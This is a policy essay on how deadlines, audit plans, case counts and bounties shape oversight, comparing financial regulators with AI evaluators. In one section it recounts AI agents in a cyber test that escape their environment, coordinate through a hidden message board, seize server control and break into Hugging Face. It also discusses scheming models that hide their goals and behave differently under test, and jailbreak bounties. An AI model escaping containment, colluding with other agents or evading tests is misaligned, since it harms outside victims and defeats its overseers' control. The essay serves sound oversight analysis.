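The figures are invented, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real example of the problem. OpenAI had trained a model to work for long periods without supervision. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take actions nobody wanted. During limited use by staff, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had not caught. It paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations.

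This is the most direct evidence that the usual tests can miss dangers that appear in longer use. It does not show that a lack of time was the reason, because the old tests might have missed the failures however long the team ran them. Better tests may also reveal such failures sooner next time, for example by starting an agent partway through a long task.

Computing power helps even less when a study depends on people. To learn whether a model helps a novice do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people and give them time to try. Studies of harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, are just as hard to speed up. A team with five days will tend to run automated question sets and skip these studies, so the dangers they would have revealed are the most likely to be missed.

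### OpenAI's pauses and stage reviews

OpenAI twice interrupted its own schedule in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Staff used the time to strengthen training environments and extend monitoring, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

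The company also introduced a deadline that works in the opposite way to the FDA's, because a slow investigation stops the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. The weak point is the judgment that an alert is false. If managers judged the monitoring team by how rarely it interrupted training, there would be a strong incentive to dismiss alerts, though there is no evidence that managers do this.

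The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, so evaluators did not gain 11 extra days of testing, though they may have returned to a safer system. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. Any company that gives its overseers more time when its competitors do not will face the same disadvantage.

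OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a more lasting arrangement. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company is also introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had said in September that the company wanted such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, but admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

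A stage review has an advantage over a deadline because it depends on whether there is enough evidence, not on whether time is up. It also comes earlier than a pre-launch test, so a delay disrupts fewer plans. But reviewers can still feel rushed if the next team is waiting for the model. Whether they resist that pressure will depend on how often they send a model back and what happens to those who do.

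### A fixed minimum testing period

A simpler remedy would be a rule that no company may release a frontier model until evaluators have had it for a fixed minimum time, say 60 days. Evaluators would then not have to bargain for each extra week with a company whose goodwill they need. Outsiders could easily check compliance. If the rule applied to every developer, careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage against hasty ones.

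A model can still cause harm while its public release is delayed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company's own use of a model can be dangerous, and that thieves could steal a model the company only stores. It recommends evaluations earlier in development instead of a single check before release. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and its long-running model misbehaved while only staff were using it. A waiting period before public release would not have prevented either incident.

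AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and warns against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal use. One reason is that a company could spend the 60 days using its unreleased model to build the next one, while the public knew less about what AI could do. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers only release, but a much weaker one to a rule that also limits internal use until the first tests are complete.

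Sixty days would also be longer than a minor update needs and too short for some studies of long-running agents or human users. A company might treat the minimum as the normal allowance and plan each launch for day 61, which would again make it hard for evaluators to ask for more time. The NHS's change suggests a better design, in which the evaluator and the company agree a period for each model based on its risks, subject to a legal minimum.

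The evaluation period should also begin only when evaluators have the access they need, and restart if the company changes the model substantially. If it began when training ended, it could be half over before outsiders received a working connection. An unexplained result should pause the evaluation period until someone has investigated it. Otherwise, a team that discovered something worrying on day 59 would have one day to find out what it meant.

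## Completing the plan: what internal audit shows about risks nobody scheduled

An overseer's plan determines where it looks, within the time its deadline allows. Internal auditors have worked to annual plans for decades, and organisations often judge them by how much of the plan they finish.

An internal audit department checks whether an organisation's safeguards work. At a bank, for example, it might test whether branches get a customer's consent before opening an account. The department's head, the chief auditor, normally answers to senior management on daily matters and to the board of directors on findings. Each year the chief auditor assesses the organisation's risks, draws up a list of audits and asks the board to approve it.

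### What auditors are judged by

In 2015, a global survey asked chief auditors to name all the measures their organisations used to judge their departments. Seago's *Delivering on the Promise* reports the answers of 2,641 of them.

| Measure | Share of chief auditors naming it |
|---|---|
| Percentage of the audit plan completed | 66% |
| Timely closure of the problems auditors reported | 42% |
| Completion of mandated coverage | 41% |
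| Client satisfaction | 38% |
| Meeting expectations agreed with key stakeholders | 32% |
| Hours spent against hours budgeted | 29% |
| No formal measures | 15% |

The three most common measures all concern finishing tasks. When the same chief auditors chose the five activities that brought their organisations the most value, 37% included identifying emerging risks, but none of the survey's nine performance measures covered this. Augustino Mbogella, chief auditor of a Tanzanian bank, told Seago that most audit work involves checking whether staff follow a safeguard, and that little or none involves checking whether the safeguard would reduce the risk.

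Plan completion was still prominent in February 2026, when European branches of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, polled 304 chief auditors. About three quarters had performance indicators. IIA Netherlands' *EU-MINI BENCHMARK* sorts the indicators they thought worth sharing into five main groups and puts plan completion and timeliness first. It gives no figure for how many departments used each one, so it cannot show whether plan completion has become more or less common as a measure since 2015.

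The IIA knows that such measures can mislead. Its 2024 standards require chief auditors to measure their department's performance and to consult the board and senior management when setting targets. Its guidance on that requirement (IIA, 2025) lists plan completion as a measure of efficiency and suggests separate measures for coverage of the main risks. The guidance warns that counting audits per auditor ignores the audits' scope and quality, and that auditors judged by how many of their recommendations managers carry out may avoid making difficult ones.

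Using several measures together does not remove the problem. In a sample scorecard from the IIA's guidance, the share of audits devoted to high-risk areas counts for 40% of the score, the use of data analytics for 30%, speed for 20% and staff degrees for 10%. The imaginary department being scored devotes 42% of its audits to high-risk areas, against a target of 50%, and uses data analytics in 62%, against a target of 75%. Its overall score is 83.8 out of 100. If it cut the high-risk share to 36% but met the analytics target, its score would rise to 84.1.

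### What a completion rate leaves out

Suppose an organisation faces *R* serious risks. Its audit plan includes *K* of them, and by the end of the year the auditors have examined *C* of those. The share of serious risks examined is then

*C*/*R* = (*C*/*K*) × (*K*/*R*).

The first factor is the completion rate, which the board can see. The second is the share of serious risks that the plan includes, which nobody knows exactly because nobody has a full list. A department that completes 95% of a plan containing half the serious risks has examined less than 48% of them. In 2020, some departments' plans gave no resources to risks that the profession considered important, so those departments could complete their whole plans without examining those risks.

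The measure also discourages auditors from following up surprises. A department might plan 40 three-week audits, which fill all its time. If an auditor then notices something strange that would take 12 weeks to investigate, the investigation would displace four audits and cut the completion rate to 90%, while ignoring the problem would let the department still reach 100%.

A board can remove this penalty by letting the chief auditor change the plan during the year. The IIA's version of the measure allows this by counting completion of the plan "as adjusted and approved". The chief auditor must still explain to the board why it should drop four promised audits to investigate a suspicion. That is harder before there is strong evidence, which is when an investigation would be most useful.

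These surveys show that plan completion is a common measure of internal audit performance. They include no data on what auditors found, so they cannot show that departments judged by plan completion miss more risks than others do.

### Wells Fargo's auditors

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, is a possible test case because a regulator tried to hold its auditors personally responsible for a risk they had missed. Branch staff faced demanding sales targets, and for years many of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million. The bank later estimated that staff might have opened about 3.5 million such accounts.

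The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation, published in 2017, which found that the auditors had tested the processes for detecting, investigating and correcting sales violations and had generally judged them effective. But the auditors had not usually tried to find out why so many employees were breaking the rules. This is the gap Mbogella described. Auditors can correctly conclude that a bank deals with each reported violation properly without ever asking whether its sales targets are causing the violations.

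In January 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ordered the former chief auditor, David Julian, to pay $7 million. It ordered Paul McLinko, a senior member of the audit department, to pay $1.5 million. The regulator later settled for much smaller sums.

Julian's defence was that branch managers and risk officers were responsible for controlling sales practices, and the auditors' job was to test their controls. This argument has some force, because an auditor who also manages a risk can no longer judge independently how well the bank manages it. But it does not fully answer the criticism, because testing a control should include asking whether it could stop the problem. The settlements do not resolve the dispute, since a regulator may accept less money for many reasons.

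The Wells Fargo case is good evidence that auditors can examine a subject repeatedly and miss the main danger in it, but it is not evidence that measuring them on plan completion makes this more likely. Neither the directors' investigation nor the regulator's case traced the auditors' failure to a target for completing audits, and auditors with no such target might have taken the same narrow view of their job. The bank's sales target clearly did harm, but it applied to the people the auditors were checking.

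### Test lists for AI models

AI evaluation teams also start from lists. A company's safety framework lists the dangers its staff should test for. OpenAI's evaluators, for example, judge new models on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists four broad risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It also sets out capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to them. The American government's voluntary review appears narrower. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described it as a review of cybersecurity capabilities lasting up to 30 days.

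*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares the European list with the public benchmarks that developers often use. An AI model classified 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of the code's 13 capabilities and nine tendencies they tested. A question could count towards more than one.

| Capability or tendency | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact | more than 100,000 |
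| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The first row needs careful reading because most of its questions come from a general-knowledge exam, where the AI judge treated a wrong answer as a falsehood stated as fact. The judge also missed about a quarter of the capability labels that human experts had given to a sample of 597 questions, so there may be a few relevant questions among the zeros. Even if those were counted, the questions would not cover evading oversight thoroughly.

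A more serious limitation is that the six benchmarks are not the tests companies rely on to detect catastrophic dangers. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and did not examine companies' private evaluations. Most frontier developers publish some account of their tests for chemical and biological misuse, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The zeros therefore mean that a company could run all six benchmarks and learn nothing about several items on the European list, not that nobody tests for these dangers. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own.

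The gaps in these lists are documented, but we are only inferring that managers judge evaluation staff the way many organisations judge auditors, by how much of a list they finish.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused serious harm during a scheduled test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment without some of the usual safeguards, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the models, working as agents on computers, got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, looking for material to help them solve the test.

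Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, played a smaller part, and the version in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

There had been warnings for two months. In May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a request for it on an internal server. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and had also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

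On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages and again reached the internet. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

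Cyberattack ability was already on OpenAI's list, and ExploitGym was a reasonable way to measure it. But its score depends on whether a model solves the set problems. The danger was in what the agents did while working on them, including sharing information with one another and leaving the environment meant to contain them. An evaluator could have scored every run accurately without any result describing this behaviour.

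A longer list might not have been enough, because staff did see the behaviour. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. A target for finishing evaluations would have been a reason to let the June test continue, but OpenAI does not attribute the decision to one.

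### Testing only the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo's point about timing clearly holds for the main model. OpenAI did not plan to release it, so an evaluator who waited for a release version would never have tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol did go on sale, but with safeguards that had been removed for the test. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe. An accurate evaluation of the public product could therefore have revealed little about the danger inside the company.

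Apollo also gives two reasons that do not depend on timing. First, many risks depend partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert, and testing the model alone cannot reveal gaps in these procedures. Second, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

In early July, before the incident became public, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had proposed examining models during training. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers do not want and hides its intentions or abilities. Developers can miss scheming if the model misbehaves only when it can avoid being caught and they cannot follow its reasoning. Apollo thinks that signs of scheming may appear partway through training but no longer be visible by the end.

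Assessors could look for these signs by testing intermediate versions of the model, inspecting the data and rewards used in training, and reviewing the developer's record of what it noticed and what it changed in response. The record matters because a developer may remove a warning sign without fixing the problem. If it repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on more reassuring examples, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning whatever its goals are. The developer's warning signs would then become less reliable, an example of Goodhart's law.

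The argument for such assessments is plausible but unproven. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary use, which makes it hard to know what a correct test would be. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Assessors could work while training continues, without holding up a release, which would spare them some of the pressure of a short testing window.

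It is also uncertain whether outside assessors working inside OpenAI would have prevented the break-in. Employees noticed the message board in May and again in June, but the tests continued. An outside assessor might have pressed harder for an explanation, or been busy with a different question. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to what was missing in June. It recommends continuous assessment of how companies monitor their internal agents and what they allow those agents to do, with a clear route for escalating concerns.

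The assessors now entering AI companies also have agreed tasks. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These questions cover much more of a model's development than a final test does, but they still define in advance what the team is looking for.

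### Why a fixed list is still useful

A common list of tests lets outsiders compare models. Prandi and colleagues identified 23 benchmarks in wide use at five leading developers. Only one, a general-knowledge test, appeared in the published reports of all five. When each company chooses its own tests, a reader cannot easily tell whether one model is safer than another or was given easier tests.

A fixed list also makes omissions visible. A company free to choose its tests each time could quietly drop one likely to produce an embarrassing result. If a law or a published framework requires the test, the company must run it or explain the gap. Audit plans also protect auditors, because a manager who wants to keep them out of a department has to challenge a plan the board has approved. An evaluation team under pressure before a launch could similarly refuse to skip a required test by citing the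 requirement.

Given these advantages, abandoning lists would probably do more harm than good. A team with complete freedom might neglect dull but important tests, and its managers would find the omissions harder to notice. But a list reflects the dangers people knew about when they wrote it, and AI models change faster than most organisations that auditors inspect.

An overseer can keep a fixed list and still leave time for surprises. The imaginary audit department had 120 weeks of work available. If it planned 34 audits instead of 40, it would have 18 weeks in reserve, enough for the 12-week investigation without missing any scheduled audit. It would do six fewer audits, which is a real loss in a year without surprises. Managers would also have to record the reserved time separately, or the department might use it to catch up on late audits.

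Reserved time would help AI evaluators only if a test also could not count as complete while an event in it remained unexplained. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run with the 27 June alert would have stayed incomplete, whatever the models scored, until someone established why the agents were leaving each other messages.

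## Counting inspections and enforcement cases

Many regulators choose their cases as complaints and suspicions arrive, so they have no fixed plan to complete. Their superiors often count their output instead, such as inspections made or charges filed. The best-studied example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules of financial markets. It must justify its budget to Congress each year, and the most prominent performance figure in its budget reports is the number of enforcement cases it has filed.

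### The September spike

The SEC's financial year ends on 30 September. *The SEC's September Spike* (Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee, 2023) examined more than 13,000 enforcement actions from 2000 to 2020 and found that staff filed more in September than in any other month. In an earlier draft, which the researchers summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike*, September accounted for 17% of all cases, about double the average for other months.

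Innocent causes don't seem to fully explain the September spike in SEC cases. Dunshee (2023), in *SEC Enforcement's "September Spike"*, notes that the number of investigations is steady through the year. The spike also remained after the researchers controlled for investigations, recent shareholder lawsuits and market conditions. It appears in every type of case and every major category of violation, so routine procedural cases don't account for it. Staff do bring forward some cases that they would otherwise have filed in October or soon after, but too few to explain the whole increase.

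The spike could also come from staff finishing pending cases before the fiscal year ends, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The best evidence against it is that the size of the spike changes with political pressure, which would probably not happen if staff were only clearing a backlog. According to Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*, September filings rise more when the party opposing the president leads congressional oversight, and less in a new SEC chair's first year, when Congress tends to be more patient.

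The researchers also tested whether the spike depends on the previous year's total. The draft reported a larger spike when the SEC was ahead of last year's pace, but the published paper, quoted in Cooley PubCo's *ICYMI column from Matt Levine on SEC Enforcement's silly season* (2023), reports a larger spike when the agency was behind. The published result should take precedence, and it makes more sense if staff are trying to match last year's figure, which SEC attorneys told the researchers the agency uses as a benchmark. Still, because the result changed direction between versions, it is weaker evidence than the September surge itself.

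September cases were also simpler. The draft gives these figures for standalone cases, which exclude proceedings that follow from an earlier case:

| Feature of the case | September | Other months |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the defendant's cooperation | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| Names only companies as defendants | 25.6% | 22.2% |
| Alleges a breach of the main anti-fraud rule | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Settled when filed | 71.3% | 65.7% |

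In the draft, September cases were simpler only in years with a large spike. This supports the view that staff choose easier cases when they want a higher total.

The published paper estimates that defendants who settled in September paid about $132,000 less, when the average sanction was $270,000. The researchers could not observe what the same defendants would have paid in another month, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of case that staff settle in September. Defence lawyers know about the pattern, and some call it the "September sale". Lawyers who expect a better offer in September have a reason to delay settling until then.

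Texas McCombs puts the total discount at $48 million over 20 years, which is small next to the more than $4 billion in penalties the SEC ordered in 2014 alone. The choice of cases matters more, because a fraud that staff set aside may continue to cost investors money.

### Why hard cases wait

An enforcement team judged by its case count gets the same credit for a complicated fraud as for a missing form. Suppose the team has 1,000 staff-days. A routine case takes 20 days and prevents $100,000 of losses, while a fraud case takes 200 days and prevents $5 million. The team could file 50 routine cases and prevent $5 million of losses, or file five fraud cases and prevent $25 million.

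The incentive to choose simple cases is stronger near the end of the fiscal year. On 1 September, a simple case that staff can settle in three weeks can still add to the year's total, but a fraud case that needs another 60 days cannot, however much work they have already done on it. Staff may make the fraud case a priority again in October, in which case the damage is a delay of a few weeks. The September figures do not show how often that happens. Matthew Kubic, one of the researchers, told Texas McCombs that the pattern would be most worrying if complex cases waited for a very long time.

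There is some evidence of a more lasting shift. Velikonja's *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016) reviewed 15 years of SEC enforcement and found that the agency had moved towards strict-liability violations, which it can prove without showing that anyone intended to break the law. That period also included the financial crisis and changes in the law, so counting cases is only one possible cause of the shift.

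### Counting one case several times

Velikonja's main finding was that the SEC's published totals of enforcement actions were inflated. After the SEC wins a case against a stockbroker, for example, it may open another proceeding to bar the same person from the industry. It counted both as enforcement actions, and sometimes a third proceeding as well. Over the study period, these follow-on proceedings rose from 23% to 34% of all actions. In 2010, they made up 69 of the 144 actions the SEC reported over the sale of securities.

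The SEC announced a record 755 actions in 2014, and newspapers took this as a sign that the agency was getting tougher. Velikonja removed the duplicates and found that core enforcement had not increased between 2002 and 2014. A follow-on proceeding can still be worthwhile, since barring a fraudster protects future clients, but counting it inflates a total that readers take to be the number of separate offences.

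Other agencies had similar problems. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations, but it counted only the cases it had referred to them. Velikonja therefore recommends that someone outside an agency choose its performance measures, and that Congress stop threatening budgets over yearly changes in enforcement. Velikonja could check the SEC's figures only because the SEC disclosed more than most agencies.

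The SEC's current leaders have rejected the case count as a measure of performance. In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) accused the previous leadership of a "bias for volume". Its main example was 95 actions since 2022 against firms that had failed to keep records of staff messages sent outside official channels. The agency said it had identified no direct harm to investors in these cases. That test is debatable, because the missing messages may be the evidence investigators needed to find the harm.

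The SEC filed 456 actions that year, including 303 standalone cases and 69 follow-ons. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026) reports annual totals of between 583 and 862 for the previous seven years. The agency says it now concentrates on fraud, which can take two years or more to investigate. This may be true, but leaders with a low total also have a reason to criticise totals. Outsiders will be better able to judge the explanation if the promised fraud cases appear over the next few years.

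### Where inspections do the most good

Two randomised studies show how much can depend on which places inspectors visit. The one in the Indian state of Gujarat covered 960 polluting factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and assigned about half the factories at random to receive extra inspections. (A separate experiment in Gujarat changed how private pollution auditors were paid.)

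J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in which each factory in the treatment group was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and then had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which of these factories received the extra visits. Inspections in the group more than doubled, but the factories complied with pollution limits only slightly more often.

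Duflo and colleagues think the extra random visits did little because they missed the worst polluters. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the factories less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. It found more extreme violators on these visits than on the random ones. The researchers estimated, using a model fitted to the experiment, that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator often had poor information about which factories were polluting, and better monitoring would have helped.

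The American study examined inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which with its state partners can inspect less than 1% of the workplaces it oversees. One OSHA programme listed workplaces that had reported high injury rates two years earlier and chose which to inspect by lottery. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared the workplaces that were chosen with those that were not. They estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

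They then used machine learning to estimate what the same number of inspections would have achieved at other workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) reports the results:

| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest average injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times |
| Highest predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
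| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

The simple four-year average captures most of the gain. A single year's injuries can be bad luck, and an employer may have fixed the cause before the inspector arrives. Several bad years are more likely to mean a lasting problem. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) estimates the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

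These estimates are less certain than they look. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis that the researchers specified in advance. That analysis covered 13,251 workplaces and found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries over about four years, just short of statistical significance. This figure is probably too low because inspectors later visited 24% of the comparison workplaces, which the larger estimate attempts to correct for but this analysis does not. The gains from better targeting are also predictions, and OSHA would have to change which workplaces it inspects to test them.

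Both studies show that a count of inspections is a poor measure of their effect. In Gujarat the count would have more than doubled while compliance barely changed, and OSHA could have prevented perhaps twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Neither study tested whether a target for the number of inspections changes which places inspectors choose, so the results do not show that such a target leads to bad choices.

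### Giving harder cases more credit

OSHA has tried to fix the way it counts inspections. It used to make about 40,000 a year and treated the number as a target, according to EHS Today's *NSC 2015* (2015). From fiscal 2016 it gave each inspection a number of "enforcement units", with more for complex work such as investigating chemical exposure or workplace violence. OSHA (2019) later said that a simple count of inspections did not show their real impact. *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System* (Kapust, 2019) describes the broader system that replaced these weights, which also covers work that supports enforcement and help for employers who want to comply.

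Weights can remove the penalty for taking a hard case if they are large enough. In the example of the 1,000 staff-days, a fraud case takes ten times as long as a routine case, which earns one point. If a fraud case earned five points, the team would still score higher by avoiding it. At ten points, the team would score the same with either kind. The team would score higher by choosing fraud cases only if they earned more than ten points each, even though each one prevents 50 times as much loss as a routine case.

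OSHA designed its 2015 weights to encourage inspections that needed more of its inspectors' attention. Weights based on effort can make staff willing to do hard work, but they don't direct staff to the work that prevents the most harm. Basing the weights on harm would do that, but the agency would have to estimate the harm in advance, and staff could argue for generous estimates.

### The case for counting

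Counts of inspections and enforcement cases are easy to collect and understand, and they show when an agency is inactive. When the Care Quality Commission moved its inspectors onto paperwork, MPs could cite the fall in site visits to challenge it. The SEC's low number of enforcement cases in 2025 likewise gives the public a reason to ask what its staff were doing, even if they turn out to have been building large fraud cases.

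Officials who are free to choose their own cases may also choose badly or corruptly. J-PAL notes that they may pursue personal goals or inspect less often than the law requires. A minimum number of visits makes it harder for an inspector to leave a friend's factory alone for years. The Gujarat regulator used its freedom fairly well, but it is only one agency, and researchers were watching it.

Replacing the count with a success rate could be worse. Conversable Economist gives the example of American tax audits, which often target poor people who claim a tax credit, since computer records make their errors easy to prove. An audit of ten very rich people might find nothing wrong in nine cases and recover $500,000 in the tenth. Auditors who wanted a high success rate would avoid those ten people.

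A regulator could keep the advantages of a count by setting a minimum and giving no credit for exceeding it. The minimum would have to be fairly low, because although the extra visits in Gujarat came with extra money, a regulator with a fixed budget would have to cut other visits, perhaps to the factories it now visits ten times a year.

### What AI institutes report about their output

Government AI institutes publish counts of their work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote before February 2025, lists among the institute's achievements the results of testing four large language models, several tests of models before release, and a free software framework for running evaluations. These figures are old, and they describe the institute's work without showing that its budget or anyone's promotion depended on them. The idea that such counts put pressure on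 AI institutes is therefore inferred from regulators like the SEC.

The number of models tested would be a particularly poor basis for a budget, because each test would add one to the count regardless of its depth. The British institute described three levels of testing. A light test runs automatically and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A standard test adds manual work to get the best performance out of the model, and some probing by experts. The most intensive level can take several weeks and can include studies of whether people perform a dangerous task better with the model's help.

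The institute planned to run a deeper test when a lighter one produced a worrying or surprising result. A team under pressure to test more models would have a reason to treat a surprising result as noise. It would also have less reason to test the same model twice, though the institute wanted to test at intervals throughout a model's life, for instance after a developer gave it web search or other software tools. The institute also thinks test results can't be turned into a judgment about risk until someone works out how a particular ability could lead to real harm, but that work would not raise the number of models tested.

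Counting reports would distort the work of third-party evaluators in similar ways. Apollo Research's six-person, four-month assessment at OpenAI would count the same as Transluce's six-week review. An evaluator could also raise its count by splitting one investigation into several reports, much as follow-on proceedings raised the SEC's total. Any count would also partly reflect how much access companies had granted. Researchers do not yet seem to have measured whether counting output changes what AI evaluators choose to investigate.

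International testing shows what a more informative record might look like. Government institutes have run three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) sorts the participants by whether they led an exercise, ran models themselves or contributed in some other way. The EU's AI Office is recorded as taking part in two exercises, leading neither and running models in one. A count of exercises alone would not distinguish it from an institute that had led both.

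Even that record leaves out how well the tests worked. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which AI model did the scoring. For most kinds of risk, the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated scoring is the quickest way to test in more languages, so an institute judged by the number of languages it covers would have little reason to pay people to check the answers.

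## Paying red-teamers for successful attacks

Paying for successful attacks is attractive because they prove that a weakness exists, which a finished report or a completed test does not. Staff red-teamers earn a salary whatever their attacks achieve, and contractors work for an agreed fee, perhaps with a bonus. Bounties pay anyone whose report meets the published terms, and contests divide prize money among the highest scorers.

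Success can also lead to a job. The top ten in a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan won fast-tracked interviews there and at the British AI Security Institute. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and that top performers could be invited to work on tests for clients.

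### What bounties and contests pay for

The safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers several kinds of flaw, including ways for an outsider to take control of someone else's AI agent and make it do harm or leak private information. These attacks must work at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. It excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes far larger rewards for ordinary security flaws, so a researcher who can find both kinds has a reason to favor security flaws.

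OpenAI has a separate programme that pays for biology jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer all five preset questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing programme and doubled the reward. Entrants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) similarly offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for finding universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier round in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Only detailed answers to all ten counted as a universal jailbreak, so getting nine would have counted as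 a failure, even though nine answers might be very useful to a criminal.

Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google said it cared about these problems but that a bounty was the wrong way to handle faults in what a model writes. It asks people to report them through its products' feedback tools instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. When OpenAI left model safety out of its first bounty, in 2023, it said such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

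Contests give more weight to quantity. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge with the British institute, entrants attacked AI agents for a share of $170,000. Gray Swan (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as supporters, and the British and American government institutes as judges. The contest offered prizes for finding many breaks, for being first to break a particular model in a particular way, and for flagging harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. The top five entrants were ranked by speed because they tied at 924 different breaks each, probably having broken everything on offer.

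| Programme | What earns money | What is out of scope | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
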